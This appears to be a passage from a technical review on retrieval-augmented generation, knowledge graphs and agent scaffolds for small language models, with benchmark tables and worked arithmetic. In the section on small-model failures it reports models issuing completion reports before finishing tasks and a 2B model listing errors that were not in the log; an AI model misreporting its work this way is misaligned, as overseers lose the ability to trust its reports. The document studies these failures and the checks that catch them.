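| AGI Eval (school and law entrance exams) | 56.2 | 54.6 | 58.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 46.9 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| GPQA, graduate-level physics | 26.7 | 28.9 | 29.4 |
| GPQA, graduate-level biology | 47.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
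| GPQA, graduate-level chemistry | 25.7 | 24.6 | 29.0 |

The paper reports its main gains in relative terms. The 33% gain on MMLU Pro is 13.3 percentage points, and the 19% gain on MATH is 9 points. These are still large improvements on tests that many researchers had thought retrieval couldn't help with. Retrieving from Wikipedia alone helped little, which may explain why earlier work with Wikipedia was discouraging. On MATH, the model scored 52.7% when it retrieved only from mathematics pages, higher than with Wikipedia or general web text.

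A passage can help with a reasoning problem by supplying a theorem, a worked example of the same type, or the problem itself. Lyu and colleagues removed paragraphs whose wording closely overlapped with test questions, but this filter could miss a reworded copy.

A good document collection can substantially raise a small model's exam scores, but the same collection also helps larger models. The gains persisted in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

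### When a small model can't use the passage

These results depend on the model being able to read a passage and take the answer from it. Pandey found that models of 7 billion parameters or fewer mostly couldn't. With oracle retrieval, they still failed on 85% to 100% of the questions they hadn't been able to answer alone. Adding passages, whether from a real search or the oracle, also caused them to get wrong 42% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly alone.

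Both 100% figures come from a 360-million-parameter model that had only 11 correct answers to lose. For the three models between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the ranges are 85% to 90% and 42% to 64%.

With these rates, we can use the accounting formula from the previous section to work out when retrieval helps. It raises accuracy only if the share of answers it corrects, (1 − K)·C·U, is greater than the share it turns from right to wrong, K·(1 − r). In the table, "search" means ordinary embedding search, and the last two columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

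| Model | K | r, search | C·U, search | r, oracle | C·U, oracle | Change, search | Change, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.090 | 0.360 | 0.046 | 0.430 | 0.100 | −1.6 | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.136 | 0.464 | 0.062 | 0.544 | 0.128 | −1.9 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.185 | 0.488 | 0.080 | 0.584 | 0.146 | −3.0 | +4.2 |

With ordinary search, every model did worse than it had without documents. Even a search that always found the answer would have added less than five points. A larger collection can't fix this, because it makes the answer more likely to be in the collection, but the problem is that the models fail to use the documents they are given.

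The instructions don't seem to be the main reason the 3B model did worse with passages. On a 200-question pilot set, it scored 19.5% with no passages, 12.0% when Pandey told it to rely on the passages, and 12.5% when told to use them only if they helped.

### The same model scores 15% and 82%

Park, Moon and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite in *MIRAGE*. They built a set of 7,560 questions, each with a passage that answers it. Qwen2-7B got 7.4% right alone and 90.2% with the passage. The much stronger GPT-4o got 45.8% alone and 91.1% with the passage, so the right passage removed nearly all of the difference between them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, used 1,000 of the same questions as a check on five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which scored 82% to 92% with the passage.

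One of those five was Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model in the table above. It scored 82.4% in this test, but only 14.6% on the questions that Pandey found it couldn't answer alone. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

**Choice of questions.** Park and colleagues kept a question only if another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered it correctly with the passage and failed without it. This removes every question whose passage is confusing or incomplete for a model of that size, so high scores partly result from the filter. Pandey didn't filter questions this way.

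Pandey counted a passage as "oracle" if it contained the answer's wording. The search covered only about 2% of Wikipedia but found such a passage for 75.6% of the questions, so many of the passages probably mention the right name or year without answering the question. Half the questions came from HotpotQA and need facts from more than one place, so a single passage would often not be enough. In 24% of its failures, the 7B model hedged or declined to answer, which is the right response when a passage doesn't support an answer.

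Pandey checked the quality of the passages by dropping the lowest-scoring 15%, and the results barely changed. Removing so few would not reveal the problem if most of the passages were unsuitable.

Under Pandey's strict exact match, "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" counts as wrong. Park and colleagues also call their measure exact match, but their examples accept full sentences that contain the answer. This difference can't explain much of the gap between the two results, since looser scoring raised Pandey's 14.6% only to about 21%.

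The studies differ in what they gave the model alongside the passage containing the answer. Park and colleagues gave it only the correct passage. Pandey put the answer passage first in the retrieved list, so others may well have followed it. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser mixed in distracting passages, accuracy in their five models fell to between 20% and 33%. But when Park and colleagues also tested one relevant passage among five, Qwen2-7B still scored 83.7%. The two mixtures kept different amounts of text containing the answer, and the large gap in results shows how sensitive small models are to such details.

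Compression to 4 bits may have played a part as well, although an uncompressed Llama model also lost accuracy when Pandey gave it passages.

The study by Ning and colleagues helps decide between these explanations. It also used strict exact match, and its models included one with only 0.6B parameters. With an ordinary search over 22 million pages, the models answered at least 16% of the questions they had missed alone. It would be strange for real search results to help a 0.6B model more than passages guaranteed to contain the answer help a 7B model, unless those passages often failed to support the answer. The Qwen3 models are newer, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

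Models also seem to lose a smaller share of their correct answers in Park and colleagues' results. Llama-2 7B answered 6.6% of the questions correctly on its own, and got one in ten of those wrong when it was given the correct passage. GPT-4o lost about one in eighty of the answers it got right on its own, compared with two in five for Pandey's 7B model.

Pandey's figures are best read as a warning about using small models with a poor document collection. When the retrieved passage answers the question and little else surrounds it, a 7-billion-parameter model can usually find the answer. Real systems fall between these two cases because their searches return a mixture of good, irrelevant and misleading text.

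### Medical questions

We might expect documents to help a great deal in medicine. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on ten sets of medical questions, using four search methods and four collections. One collection held 16.2 million research abstracts, and another held answers from the public forum Yahoo Answers.

On questions with free-text answers, retrieval changed the average score by little more than a point on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording follows a reference. The exception was BioASQ, whose questions experts wrote from research papers. There, the abstracts raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 21.7 to 27.4.

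Documents usually lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions, as the first two columns of figures show. The last three columns come from a separate test, described below.

| Model | Multiple choice, no documents | Multiple choice, with retrieval (range over four collections) | Separate test, no documents | Separate test, relevant passages | Separate test, 20 unrelated documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
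| Mistral-7B | 75.7 | 68.6–72.3 | 46 | 51 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 79.7–81.4 | 41 | 38 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 77.3–80.9 | 41 | 58 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4 | 82.3–86.9 | 41 | 66 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6 | 84.0–84.9 | 38 | 35 | 25 |

None of the three small models with documents matched either large model without them. But the large models had little advantage for documents to replace. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B was only 2.3 points behind a model ten times its size.

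High closed-book scores also make retrieval risky. If a model already answers 83% of questions correctly, losing one in twenty of those answers cancels out the gain from solving a quarter of the remaining questions. For a model that answers only 18.5% correctly, as in Pandey's test, the same rate of loss would cancel out the gain from solving just 1% of the remaining questions.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by how poorly they use evidence, although they acknowledge they didn't measure this directly. *Ruling Out to Rule In* (2026) attributes the problem to the search instead, citing earlier work in which as little as 22% of the text retrieved for medical benchmarks was relevant.

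The separate test bears on this dispute. It used 100 yes/no/maybe research questions for which a judging model had found the retrieved text sufficient. The figures in the table are for BM25 search. With relevant passages, Llama-3.1-8B gained 17 points and Llama-3.1-70B gained 25, so poor search must explain some of the main experiment's disappointing results. But the two Qwen models gained nothing even from relevant text, which supports the other side. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points mean little.

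Adding 20 unrelated documents pushed all five models below their scores without documents and below the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. Scores this low suggest that something besides ordinary confusion contributed. For instance, the models may have chosen "maybe" too often or given replies that the scoring software couldn't read.

Size doesn't explain which models benefited from the relevant passages, since Llama-3.1-8B improved and Qwen2.5-72B didn't. Training may matter more. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* presents two models, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters, trained specifically to work from documents and quote them. On standard tests whose questions require several documents, they are competitive with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Pandey tested a general-purpose model close in size to the smaller one, with 360 million parameters, and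 it answered no questions correctly when given passages to read.

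## When does a knowledge graph help a smaller model?

Some questions need two facts from different documents, and ordinary search often finds only one. It compares each passage with the question, so it can miss a passage that is relevant only because of something in another passage. A knowledge graph stores these connections in advance by recording facts as entities (people, places, products) and labelled relations between them, such as "parent of". Retrieval through a knowledge graph is often called GraphRAG.

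### Turning text into a graph

*RAGU* (Komarov, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the process on two sentences about the computer scientist Dennis Ritchie. According to the text, he created the C programming language and co-created Unix, and his father, Alistair, worked at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey.

1. A language model lists the entities in each chunk of text and gives each one a type from a fixed list of 29. It finds nine in the Ritchie text.
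2. The model then lists relations between those entities, choosing from 49 types. The software rejects any relation that involves an entity not on the list. Eight relations result, including "Alistair E. Ritchie, parent of, Dennis Ritchie".
3. The software merges entries with the same name and type, since an entity may come up in hundreds of chunks, and the model condenses their descriptions into one.
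4. A clustering algorithm sorts the entities into groups with many links among them, and the model writes a short report on each group. One group here contains Dennis Ritchie and his creations, and the other contains his father, Bell Laboratories and its location.

Mistakes can enter at each step. The Ritchie graph links him to the C language with the relation "works as", perhaps because the fixed list of relations, taken from a dataset of Russian news, had nothing closer. Extraction can also reverse a fact. *LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence stating that Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for relativity, which can enter the graph as a claim that he did.

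### Following links and reading summaries

Zhuang and colleagues also work through a two-step question, "What nationality is Beatrice I, Countess Of Burgundy's husband?" One passage says that Beatrice married Frederick Barbarossa, and another that Frederick was elected King of Germany in 1152. Ordinary search can find the first passage by Beatrice's name. But the sentence about the election doesn't mention Beatrice, Burgundy or a husband, so passages about other countesses may well rank above it.

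A graph system can start at Beatrice, follow the link to Frederick and retrieve passages about both. In Zhuang and colleagues' LinearRAG, the links are sentences that mention two entities together. Each entity in the question starts with a score. In every round, scores pass along the links to other entities, multiplied by the linking sentence's similarity to the question.

Suppose Beatrice starts with a score of 1, the marriage sentence has a similarity of 0.6 and the election sentence 0.5. Frederick gets 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 in the first round, and Germany gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 in the second. A cutoff removes entities with low scores, which stops the search from spreading across the whole corpus.

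LinearRAG then ranks passages with personalised PageRank, which another graph system, HippoRAG 2, also uses. This method models a walk through the graph that starts at the question's entities, follows links at random and occasionally jumps back to the start. The passages visited most often rank highest.

Following links doesn't help much with a question like "What are the main themes of these interviews?", because the answer is spread over the whole collection. Microsoft's GraphRAG answers such questions from the group reports, after rating how relevant each one is. This takes a lot of reading. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measured an average of 326,200 tokens per question, compared with 4,213 for ordinary retrieval. Following links can require far less reading. In tests reported in *When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues,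 2025), HippoRAG 2 used about 1,000 tokens per question, and ordinary retrieval used about 900.

### The size of the answering model

Xiang and colleagues built GraphRAG-Bench, a set of questions about cancer-treatment guidelines and old novels. Each question calls for a single fact, reasoning across several facts, a summary, or creative work such as retelling an event as a newspaper article.

In one experiment, three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes answered the medical questions, first with ordinary retrieval and then with HippoRAG 2. Three quarters of each score depends on how well the statements in an answer match a reference answer, and the rest on how similar the two answers are in overall meaning, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that 60% of the answers were right.

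| Question type | 3B, ordinary | 3B, graph | 7B, ordinary | 7B, graph | 14B, ordinary | 14B, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 58.7 | 60.2 | 57.5 | 65.7 | 57.6 | 66.0 |
| Reasoning | 52.3 | 58.1 | 53.5 | 64.3 | 56.0 | 62.6 |
| Summaries | 58.7 | 58.7 | 60.5 | 64.3 | 62.0 | 65.0 |
| Creative | 54.9 | 51.3 | 55.7 | 51.9 | 60.9 | 62.1 |
| Average | 56.1 | 57.1 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.1 | 63.9 |

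On average, the graph added about one point for the 3-billion-parameter model and almost five for each of the other two. Xiang and colleagues suggest that 7 billion parameters is a practical minimum, because smaller models can't reason well enough to use what the graph retrieves.

The breakdown by question type only partly supports this explanation. The 3B model gained almost six points on reasoning questions, where weak reasoning should hurt it most. Between 3B and 7B, the graph's benefit grew most on single-fact questions, from 1.5 points to 8.2. The threshold is also based on three models from one family. The paper reports a second set of scores for HippoRAG 2 with the 14B model, which differ from the first by up to 1.5 points on a question type. A five-point gain is probably real, but the exact minimum model size is uncertain.

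The 7B model with the graph scored 2.4 points higher than the 14B model with ordinary retrieval. When both had the graph, the 14B model led by 2.4 points. The graph widened the gap between the smallest and largest models from 3.0 points to 6.8.

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model stronger than the small models, built the graph, and Xiang and colleagues reused it for every model so that only the answering model would vary. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of size, but it means that part of the small models' gain came from GPT-4o-mini's processing of the documents. A hospital that can't send its records to an outside provider would need a local model to build the graph.

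The questions may also favour graphs, because the team wrote them from links between facts that GPT-4.1 had extracted from the texts. Real users' questions may not follow such links as closely.

### Are the reported gains real?

Zhuang and colleagues argue that graphs often bring in too much irrelevant text. On the medical questions, systems such as LightRAG and the original HippoRAG found somewhat more of the necessary evidence than ordinary retrieval, but the relevance of their retrieved text was only 37% to 55%, compared with 63% for ordinary retrieval. Small models can lose accuracy when distracting passages surround the right one.

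But the criticism applies to some graph systems much more than others. The paper's detailed table of relevance scores omits HippoRAG 2, the system in the model-size experiment, though Xiang and colleagues did measure it. On single-fact questions, its relevance was 88%, compared with 65% for ordinary retrieval with a reranker, although it found less of the necessary evidence (79% compared with 88%). On reasoning questions, its relevance was slightly lower, at 81% compared with 86%.

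Another problem is that several GraphRAG papers score answers by asking a language model to choose the better of two. Zeng and colleagues tested this method by comparing LightRAG with itself. One set of answers won 90% of the time when it was longer and came first in the prompt. With the order effect removed, a length difference of 25 tokens, in answers averaging about 200, could still produce a gap of more than 50 points in win rates.

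The team then compared three graph systems with ordinary retrieval more carefully. They showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders, matched the answers' lengths, allowed ties and repeated the comparison 25 times. LightRAG's developers had reported that it beat ordinary retrieval on 66.7% of questions about agriculture textbooks, but in this comparison it won on 39.1%. Allowing ties explains some of the drop, but ordinary retrieval came out ahead overall. The best graph system, Fast-GraphRAG, led ordinary retrieval by less than eight points on average over three collections.

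Zeng and colleagues also wrote their questions from a knowledge graph, which if anything should have helped the graph systems. Their results are a good reason to distrust large win rates, but they don't show that graphs are useless. The graph systems' advantage generally grew with the size of the collection, and ordinary retrieval did much worse on questions that drew on many linked facts than on those about one entity or relation.

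### Can a small model build the graph?

Building a graph requires running a language model over the entire corpus, often more than once. Xiang and colleagues found that HippoRAG 2 used 330,000 tokens on one novel of about 56,000 tokens, and Microsoft's GraphRAG used 655,000.

A small local model could make this much cheaper. Komarov and colleagues estimate that their system costs about $0.001 per document on a rented graphics processor, compared with $0.10 for Microsoft's GraphRAG using GPT-4o. But most of that difference comes from GPT-4o's price. The same 40,000 tokens per document would cost about $0.006 at the input price they list for GPT-4o-mini.

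They argue that a small model should be enough to build a knowledge graph, because the task needs mostly language skills, such as understanding a passage and extracting facts from it. They hypothesize that a model's knowledge of the world grows almost in proportion to its number of parameters, while its language skills grow much more slowly.

The main evidence comes from running Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two Russian-language tests. On a general-knowledge quiz, the largest model scored 21.1 times as high as the smallest. On questions where the text supplied all the facts, the largest scored only four times as high.

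These figures support the claim that the quiz score grows faster with model size than the reading score, but not the claim that knowledge grows almost in proportion to size. The largest model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. Comparing these two models, a tenfold increase in size multiplies the quiz score by about 4.1 and the reading score by about 1.9.

Ratios also exaggerate progress on a test where the smallest model scores close to zero. No model that starts above 5% can improve 21-fold, because the maximum score is 100%. A rise from 1% to 21% is larger as a ratio than a rise from 20% to 80%, but much smaller in points. The comparison covers only one family of models and one test of each kind, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the choice of tests.

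Results on building the graph itself are more relevant. Komarov and colleagues combined scores for finding entities and relations and for describing both into one score. The ordinary Qwen2.5 models scored 0.356 at 7 billion parameters, 0.396 at 14 billion and 0.416 at 32 billion. More than quadrupling the size raised the score by only 17%, which fits the hypothesis well.

The team's own 7-billion-parameter model, Meno-Lite-0.1, scored 12.5% higher than the 32B model. This is stronger evidence for the value of specialised training than for how skill depends on size, because Meno-Lite had trained on other documents from the test's dataset, with the same entity and relation types, and the team didn't give the 32B model the same training.

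The advantage in building graphs also almost disappeared in the final answers. Replacing the ordinary 7B model with Meno-Lite changed scores on GraphRAG-Bench by one point or less, and answers based on graphs from models of 3 to 14 billion parameters scored within about two points of each other. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a graph cheaply, but it doesn't show that the graphs were equally good, because GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers and may have compensated for flaws in the graphs.

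Xiang and colleagues tested small models answering from a graph built by a stronger model, while Komarov and colleagues tested a stronger model answering from graphs built by small models. We can't tell from either experiment how well one small model would both build a graph and answer from it.

A graph can also leave out the relations, which are the hardest part to extract. LinearRAG uses lightweight software to recognise names, then links each name to the sentences and passages that contain it. The answering model can read the relations in the original sentences. LinearRAG indexed one collection in 250 seconds without using any language-model tokens, while HippoRAG 2 took 1,147 seconds and used 6.2 million tokens.

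On that collection, GPT-4o-mini answered 63.7% of questions correctly with LinearRAG, 55.0% with HippoRAG 2 and 43.0% with ordinary retrieval. A small model might benefit less, but LinearRAG does not need a strong model to build the graph.

### Questions that warrant a graph

*Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. It tests two uses of the same graph with four inexpensive models. One set-up adds facts from the graph to the prompt alongside the passages that ordinary search found. The other uses the graph's links to find up to two more passages.

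They tried both on 50 "bridge" questions, where one passage leads to another, as in the Beatrice example, and on 50 comparison questions that name both subjects.

| | Bridge questions | Comparison questions |
|---|---|---|
| All needed passages found, ordinary search | 22% | 86% |
| All needed passages found, with graph links | 46% | 98% |
| Accuracy, ordinary search | 48.5% | 92.0% |
| Accuracy, graph facts added to the prompt | 50.5% | 91.0% |
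| Accuracy, extra passages from graph links | 65.5% | 93.0% |

The graph helped by raising the coverage term in the earlier accounting formula. It helped little when the search had already found the necessary passages, or when the graph only restated facts from them.

The graph set-up also gave the models up to five passages instead of three, and Jonah and colleagues didn't test ordinary search with five passages. The extra passages probably explain only a small part of the 17-point gain. When Zhuang and colleagues increased ordinary retrieval from three passages to five on questions from the same source, accuracy rose by 2.6 points.

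Nearly all the improvement came from following one link, from a name in the question to other passages connected with that name. Following a second link completed the evidence for only one more bridge question. Some of the remaining failures occurred because the same name appeared in different forms, so merging duplicates properly may help more than building a deeper graph.

Komarov and colleagues found a similar pattern on three other sets of questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote short answers for all three sets, and the table shows the answer-correctness scores. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and answering the questions in the other two sets requires facts from several passages.

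| Question set | Ordinary retrieval | RAGU, graph built by Meno-Lite | HippoRAG 2, graph built by a 20B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 71.7 | 72.8 | 72.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 53.7 | 55.1 | 63.5 |
| MuSiQue | 36.6 | 40.7 | 54.4 |

A graph is therefore most worth building when many questions depend on a chain of names across documents, such as "Which of our suppliers are owned by a company under sanctions?" It adds little to a lookup like the Kestrel refund limit, where the question already contains the words that identify the right policy. Questions about the themes of a whole collection may justify group reports, if the user is willing to use hundreds of thousands of tokens per answer.

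System builders can check this before building a graph by counting, on a sample of real questions, how often ordinary search misses a necessary passage that shares a name with one it found. If search already finds the right passages and the small model still answers wrongly, a graph is unlikely to help. Even when search misses passages, an agent that searches again after reading the first results might find them without a graph. The comparisons above don't test that alternative.

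## How do workflows and checks help a weak model finish multi-step tasks?

Many jobs take a long series of steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes twenty steps without an error only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

Now suppose the scaffold checks every step, catches 80% of errors and allows one retry, which also succeeds 95% of the time. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988, so the same model completes all 20 steps with probability 0.988²⁰ ≈ 79%.

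This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that an earlier mistake doesn't make a later one more likely and a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. It also assumes that the check never rejects correct work.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the first assumption with a simple task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

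The team then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and the effect was no weaker in larger models. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not have this problem. For the other models, catching an error early helps more than the formula suggests, because the error would have caused others. But a retry may help less if the model tends to fail on the same step again.

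### Splitting the task

Giving each step to a fresh copy of a model can keep it from seeing its old mistakes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper cites earlier tests in which leading models, working alone, failed beyond five or six disks.

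Their scaffold makes a new model call for every move and supplies only what that move requires. It collects answers until one leads all the others by k votes. If the model gives the correct answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the correct answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

At p = 0.95 and k = 3, each step succeeds 99.985% of the time and a twenty-step job 99.7% of the time. With k = 6, the scaffold would solve even the million-move puzzle about 98% of the time. It also discards badly formatted replies, which often contain bad reasoning. The scaffold completed the puzzle without an error, using relatively small models that do not reason at length.

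*LEAD* (2026) found that isolating the steps in this way improved reliability on long tasks more than simply cutting old text from the context.

Few real jobs divide into steps as neatly as this puzzle. Each move depends only on where the disks are now, and Meyerson and colleagues started with the task already divided into steps. Voting also works only if the correct answer is the model's most likely one. If a wrong answer is the most likely, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

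### Fixed workflows and free loops

A fixed workflow, like the bill-conversion pipeline from the first section, spares a weak model decisions it might get wrong, such as what to do next and when to stop. But Guo and colleagues point out that a workflow that only prepares the input for each step has no built-in way to detect when the work has gone wrong, or to recover. In a free loop, the model chooses each action after seeing the last result, so it can respond to unexpected results but has more chances to stray from the task.

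Agentless, a 2024 system for software engineering, provided early evidence for the narrow approach. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) cites it as showing that a deliberately narrow scaffold can outperform agentic ones. Many current scaffolds combine the two approaches, letting the model choose its actions while ordinary software manages its context, checks for repetition and determines whether the work is finished.

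### Tools, summaries and plans

These additions can also do harm. To measure their effects separately, Wang and colleagues built a scaffold with three switches and tested it with two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B, on the 107 medical tasks described in the first section.

- **Summaries.** When the history gets long, the model condenses the older part.
- **Plan.** The model keeps a list of steps, which the scaffold shows it on every turn.
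- **Direct tools.** The model sees a full description of every tool. With this switched off, it has to search for a tool and then run it through a general-purpose command.

The table shows what happened when the researchers switched off one mechanism. The first figure is the change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the figure in brackets is token use relative to the full scaffold.

| Switched off | Model | Clinical calculations | Searching long records | Data workflows | Hospital web portals |
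|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Qwen3.6 | +0.01 (×1.1) | −0.12 (×0.5) | −0.04 (×0.4) | −0.39 (×0.3) |
| Summaries | GPT-OSS | −0.01 (×1.0) | +0.06 (×0.8) | +0.02 (×0.6) | −0.17 (×0.4) |
| Plan | Qwen3.6 | −0.02 (×1.0) | −0.04 (×0.8) | +0.01 (×0.9) | 0.00 (×0.7) |
| Plan | GPT-OSS | −0.02 (×0.4) | −0.01 (×0.7) | +0.02 (×0.9) | −0.18 (×0.2) |
| Direct tools | Qwen3.6 | 0.00 (×3.0) | −0.14 (×2.4) | +0.01 (×2.6) | 0.00 (×0.8) |
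| Direct tools | GPT-OSS | −0.04 (×3.2) | −0.06 (×1.3) | −0.04 (×1.9) | −0.15 (×1.0) |

Hiding tools behind a search often doubled or tripled token use here, although it is meant to save context. The models usually found the right tool but then called it by name instead of through the general-purpose command, so the scaffold rejected the call. This happened in 95 of Qwen's 96 calculation runs.

Hermes, a publicly available scaffold, has a similar feature. Turning it off raised Qwen's score from 0.17 to 0.50 on 12 web tasks. GPT-OSS then used the browser in all 24 of its runs, up from 3, but still completed none of the tasks.

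Planning also made GPT-OSS use two and a half times as many tokens on the calculations, for no clear gain. On the web portals, though, removing the plan cut the same model's median run from about 177 turns to 63, and its score fell from 0.18 to roughly zero. Low token use in the table can therefore mean that a model stopped early. It can also mean that the run was cut off, as in 67 of 72 web runs where Qwen worked without summaries and its history exceeded the input limit.

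Wang and colleagues set that limit at 65,536 tokens to make summaries necessary. In ordinary scaffolds with the models' full context windows, summarising happened in only 2–5% of runs, too rarely to explain much of the difference between two products.

Shortening command output carries a similar risk. Mingbird, the scaffold that Wang and Huang built for small models, keeps only the last 2,500 characters of a long output and instructs the model to save the rest to a file if it needs it. In one small test, the important error messages were cut because they were about 4,600 characters from the end. A 2-billion-parameter model did not follow the instruction and listed three plausible errors that were not in the log. Its score fell from 1.00 to 0.35. In a second test, the model saved the output and searched the file, and its score rose from 0.48 to 0.62.

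### How small models fail

Mingbird is an open scaffold designed for models of 1 to 9 billion parameters running on a consumer PC. Wang and Huang compared it with three others, goose, opencode and agent-mini. They ran four models under each scaffold on 18 tasks, for 288 runs in total. The tasks included cleaning a dataset, fixing a bug and writing a short literature review. An ordinary program scored the files left in the working folder and gave partial credit.

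Under the other three scaffolds, runs typically failed because the task was never attempted or was soon abandoned, not because the answer was wrong. The 2B model scored zero in 31 of its 54 runs under these scaffolds, and 53 of the 54 stopped within two minutes, although the time limit was at least 90 minutes. Across all four models, opencode never used a tool in 21 of its 72 runs. The software running agent-mini recorded eight lost connections as completed runs.

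Models also produced completion reports before finishing their tasks. Mingbird rejected at least one such report in 40 of its 72 runs, because a file was missing, a test had failed or the plan was out of date. Twenty of those 40 runs later produced everything required, and 36 earned at least half credit.

Small models can also get stuck repeating themselves. During development, one made 156 identical tool calls in a single run without producing a file. Mingbird now sends a reminder after five calls in a row to the same tool. After eight, it disables the tool if at least four consecutive calls were identical. Some form of loop detection activated in 34 of the 72 runs.

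In a separate test with the 2B model, the detector interrupted repeated calls, but the average score was 0.67 with or without it. It may still have saved time. The detector can also miss loops, because a change in the request resets its count of identical calls. In a later version, a 4B model alternated between loading the same two instruction files until it ran out of steps, and the detector never stopped it.

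### What completion checks are worth

Before Mingbird accepts a task as finished, it checks that the model has done some work, that any tests in the folder pass, that the files named in the model's summary exist and that the plan is complete. It also reminds the model to update its to-do list and shows it the original task again.

Wang and Huang measured the effect by running the 2B model on 18 new tasks, three times in each of three set-ups. The average score was 0.861 with everything on, 0.755 without the four checks and 0.710 without the checks or the reminder. Together, the checks and reminder raised the score by 0.152, with a 95% interval from 0.064 to 0.246. The reminder alone added 0.045, which was too small to distinguish from chance. All three set-ups showed the model the original task again, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of that step.

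For this model, at least, an instruction to check its work was no substitute for software that runs the check and keeps the task going if anything is missing. Wang and Huang told the model to re-read the task, verify every required file and continue if anything was missing. Mingbird's score on the new tasks fell from 0.845 to 0.801 and goose's from 0.327 to 0.281, while agent-mini's rose from 0.254 to 0.308 and opencode's stayed at 0.029. None of the changes in Mingbird's lead was statistically significant.

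ZeroClaw, another scaffold in the medical study, has a much simpler check that reminds the model if it hasn't saved an answer file. This reminder raised Qwen's score on record searches from 0.42 to 0.51, because Qwen often had the right answer but hadn't saved it. With a similar reminder in Hermes, GPT-OSS saved four more answers, but all were wrong.

Good tests help more, but users may not have them. On two of the 18 original tasks, Mingbird ran the same test file that the scoring program used. When Wang and Huang turned off the test check in a later version, the 2B model's score on one of these tasks, a bug fix, fell from 1.0 to 0.571. Excluding both tasks barely changed the overall comparison, but users without ready-made tests probably won't get the full benefit on similar work.

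### Can the 2B model beat larger ones?

These are the average scores from the 288 runs:

| Scaffold | 2B model | 4B model | 12B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.821 | 0.876 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| goose | 0.271 | 0.801 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| opencode | 0.017 | 0.465 | 0.539 | 0.896 |
| agent-mini | 0.247 | 0.706 | 0.576 | 0.092 |

The 2B model scored 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in goose, which was the best of the other scaffolds for a model that size. Its Mingbird score was also higher than the 4B and 12B models' scores in any other scaffold. The 35B model scored higher in opencode, at 0.896, and every larger model scored higher than the 2B model when both used Mingbird.

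Some of these comparisons are shaky. The 2B model's lead over the 4B model in goose is only 0.02, and each combination ran once per task. The 35B model in agent-mini usually stopped within half a minute, which Wang and Huang attribute to a fault in connecting the two. The model sizes are also closer than they look, because the 35B model uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time. The vendor's "2B" figure counts only effective parameters.

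A larger concern is that Wang and Huang built the scaffold, the tasks and the scoring program, and tuned the loop detector on one of the tasks. They also ran everything on Windows, while the other scaffolds were designed mainly for large cloud models and Unix-style systems. Opencode's score of 0.017 probably reflects a poor match with the set-up as much as a general weakness.

Mingbird kept its lead on the 18 new tasks, where the 2B model scored 0.845 in Mingbird and 0.327 in goose. Because these tasks came from the same authors, the better test is τ²-bench, an independent benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated user. With the 4B model, Mingbird completed 85.6% of 278 tasks, compared with 79.1% for the benchmark's own basic agent and 73.7% for opencode. Mingbird's lead over opencode with this model was 12 points, compared with 41 on the authors' first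 set of tasks. Without the telecom tasks, which nearly every set-up solved, Mingbird's lead over the basic agent was not statistically significant.

The completion checks probably explain part of Mingbird's advantage over goose with the 2B model. Their measured effect of 0.152 is a little over a quarter of the 0.55 gap, though the uncertainty in that effect alone means the share could be anywhere from 12% to 45%. The two figures come from different tasks and versions, so the comparison is only a rough guide. The version also matters, since a later release scored 0.126 lower with the 2B model on nine of the original tasks than the release in the table.

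### Trying many times

A scaffold can also have a cheap model attempt the whole task repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.2, this is 67% for five attempts and 89% for ten.

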